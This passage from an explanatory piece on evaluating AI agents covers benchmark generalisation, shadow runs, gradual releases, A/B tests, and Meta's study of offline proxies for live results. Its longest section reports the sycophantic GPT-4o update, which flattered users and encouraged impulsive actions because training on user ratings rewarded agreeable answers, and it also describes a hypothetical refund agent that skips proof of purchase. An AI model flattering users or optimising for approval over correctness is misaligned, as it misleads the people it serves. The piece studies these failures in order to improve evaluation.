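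Neither explanation justifies trusting a gain from training on one benchmark's kind of task. The correlations come from models that mostly improved on many kinds of task, whereas the SWE-bench gains of the seven models in the Django study mostly didn't carry over to other coding tests. Epoch AI warns that its index can also give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very good in its own field.

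Rankings are also easier to predict than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks from a selection of the tasks. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, yet the predicted order was nearly right. But these predictions were for tasks from the same benchmark. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argues that rankings often change when agents move to different settings, and cites competitions in which the order on public tasks differed from the order on hidden ones. He proposes judging agents' configurations by predictive validity, meaning the correlation between their ranks on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. His paper ends with a plan for a pilot study, so we don't yet know how well this would work.

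None of these correlations involves real users. SWE-bench Verified covers well-defined problems in public projects, and Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could fix about 90 per cent of them within an hour. A company with a private codebase and vague feature requests would have to try the agent on its own work to find out how well it performs there.

### Trying a new version on live requests

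There are four common ways to do this, and each samples something different.

| Method | What it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the new version gets copies of live requests, but its replies and payments go nowhere | The real mix of requests | How customers would have responded |
| Gradual release: a small share of customers get the new version first | Whole conversations with some real customers | Faults too rare to appear in that share |
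| A/B test: customers are assigned to the old or new version at random | Both versions with comparable customers over the same period | Anything the chosen measure doesn't capture |
| Monitoring after release | All customers | What the old version would have done, and often whether the result was right |

In a shadow run, the refund agent would finally have to handle refund requests for gifts. Someone reading the log could see it try to issue a refund without asking for proof of purchase. But as with recorded conversations, no customer answers the new version's questions, so a shadow run is most useful for judging the agent's first step.

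In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), Meta tested whether a similar method predicts live results. New versions of a conversational assistant answered 4,832 prompts taken from past conversations. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier experiments turned these estimates into a predicted change in engagement. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of seven-day A/B tests.

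They summarise agreement as

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{P+O},$$

where $P$ is the number of comparisons for which the method predicted a change, $O$ the number in which the A/B test found a significant one, and $C$ the number in which both did and agreed on the direction. In 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the formula was fixed, $F_1$ was 81.1 per cent, and the method never predicted a change in the wrong direction. The classifier's score alone, without the formula, reached only 34.3 per cent and got the direction wrong 31 times.

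This is encouraging for offline evaluation if a team has past A/B tests to calibrate it against. Without that calibration, a sensible-looking score would have repeatedly misled Meta. Agreement was strongest when the two versions used models of clearly different capability, so small prompt edits are again the hardest to judge. Many of the 113 comparisons come from the same experiment, so they are not independent, and the researchers chose their analysis after the results were in.

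The method predicts engagement, which isn't the same as success. Coming back within six hours may mean that a user enjoyed a chat assistant, but a customer who returns to a refund agent that soon probably hasn't received her money.

Live tests also need many customers. The shop can't run both versions on the same conversation, so it loses the benefit of pairing. To detect a fall in customers' success rate from 55 to 52 per cent, with the same error rates as before, it would need about 3,400 customers for each version, which would take 34 days at 200 requests a day. Anthropic recommends A/B tests for significant changes and automated evaluations for every change, which seems the only practical arrangement for most teams.

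Gradual release requires less statistical analysis but can miss rare faults. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version, it will need about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of encountering a fault that affects one request in a thousand. Someone must also notice the fault. Gradual release is still worthwhile because it limits the damage. Anthropic adopted it for riskier changes after the trouble with Claude Code.

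### GPT-4o: users liked the new version

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations of coding, mathematics, behaviour and general usefulness. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

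The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably have made things worse, by making OpenAI more confident that users liked the update. According to OpenAI, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If training pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly, a test based on ratings can show that the training raised ratings, but not whether a higher rating still means a better answer. CoinRun had the same problem, because its score rewarded both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so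 it couldn't show which goal an agent had learned.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes contributed. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough either.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. The testers were right this time, but we don't know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't judge from one case how far to trust such impressions. Their unease was at least a reason to look at the conversations more closely before the release. OpenAI caught the problem through monitoring within days, but only after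 every user had the new model.

The refund shop could make the same mistake with gifts. An A/B test would include gift refunds, but it might measure success by asking customers whether they are satisfied. Most people who receive a refund for a present someone else bought will say yes, and more readily than if the agent had asked for proof of purchase, so the faulty version would win the test. Because the survey never reaches the people who paid, the shop would have to compare the names on the refunds with the names on the orders to notice the problem.
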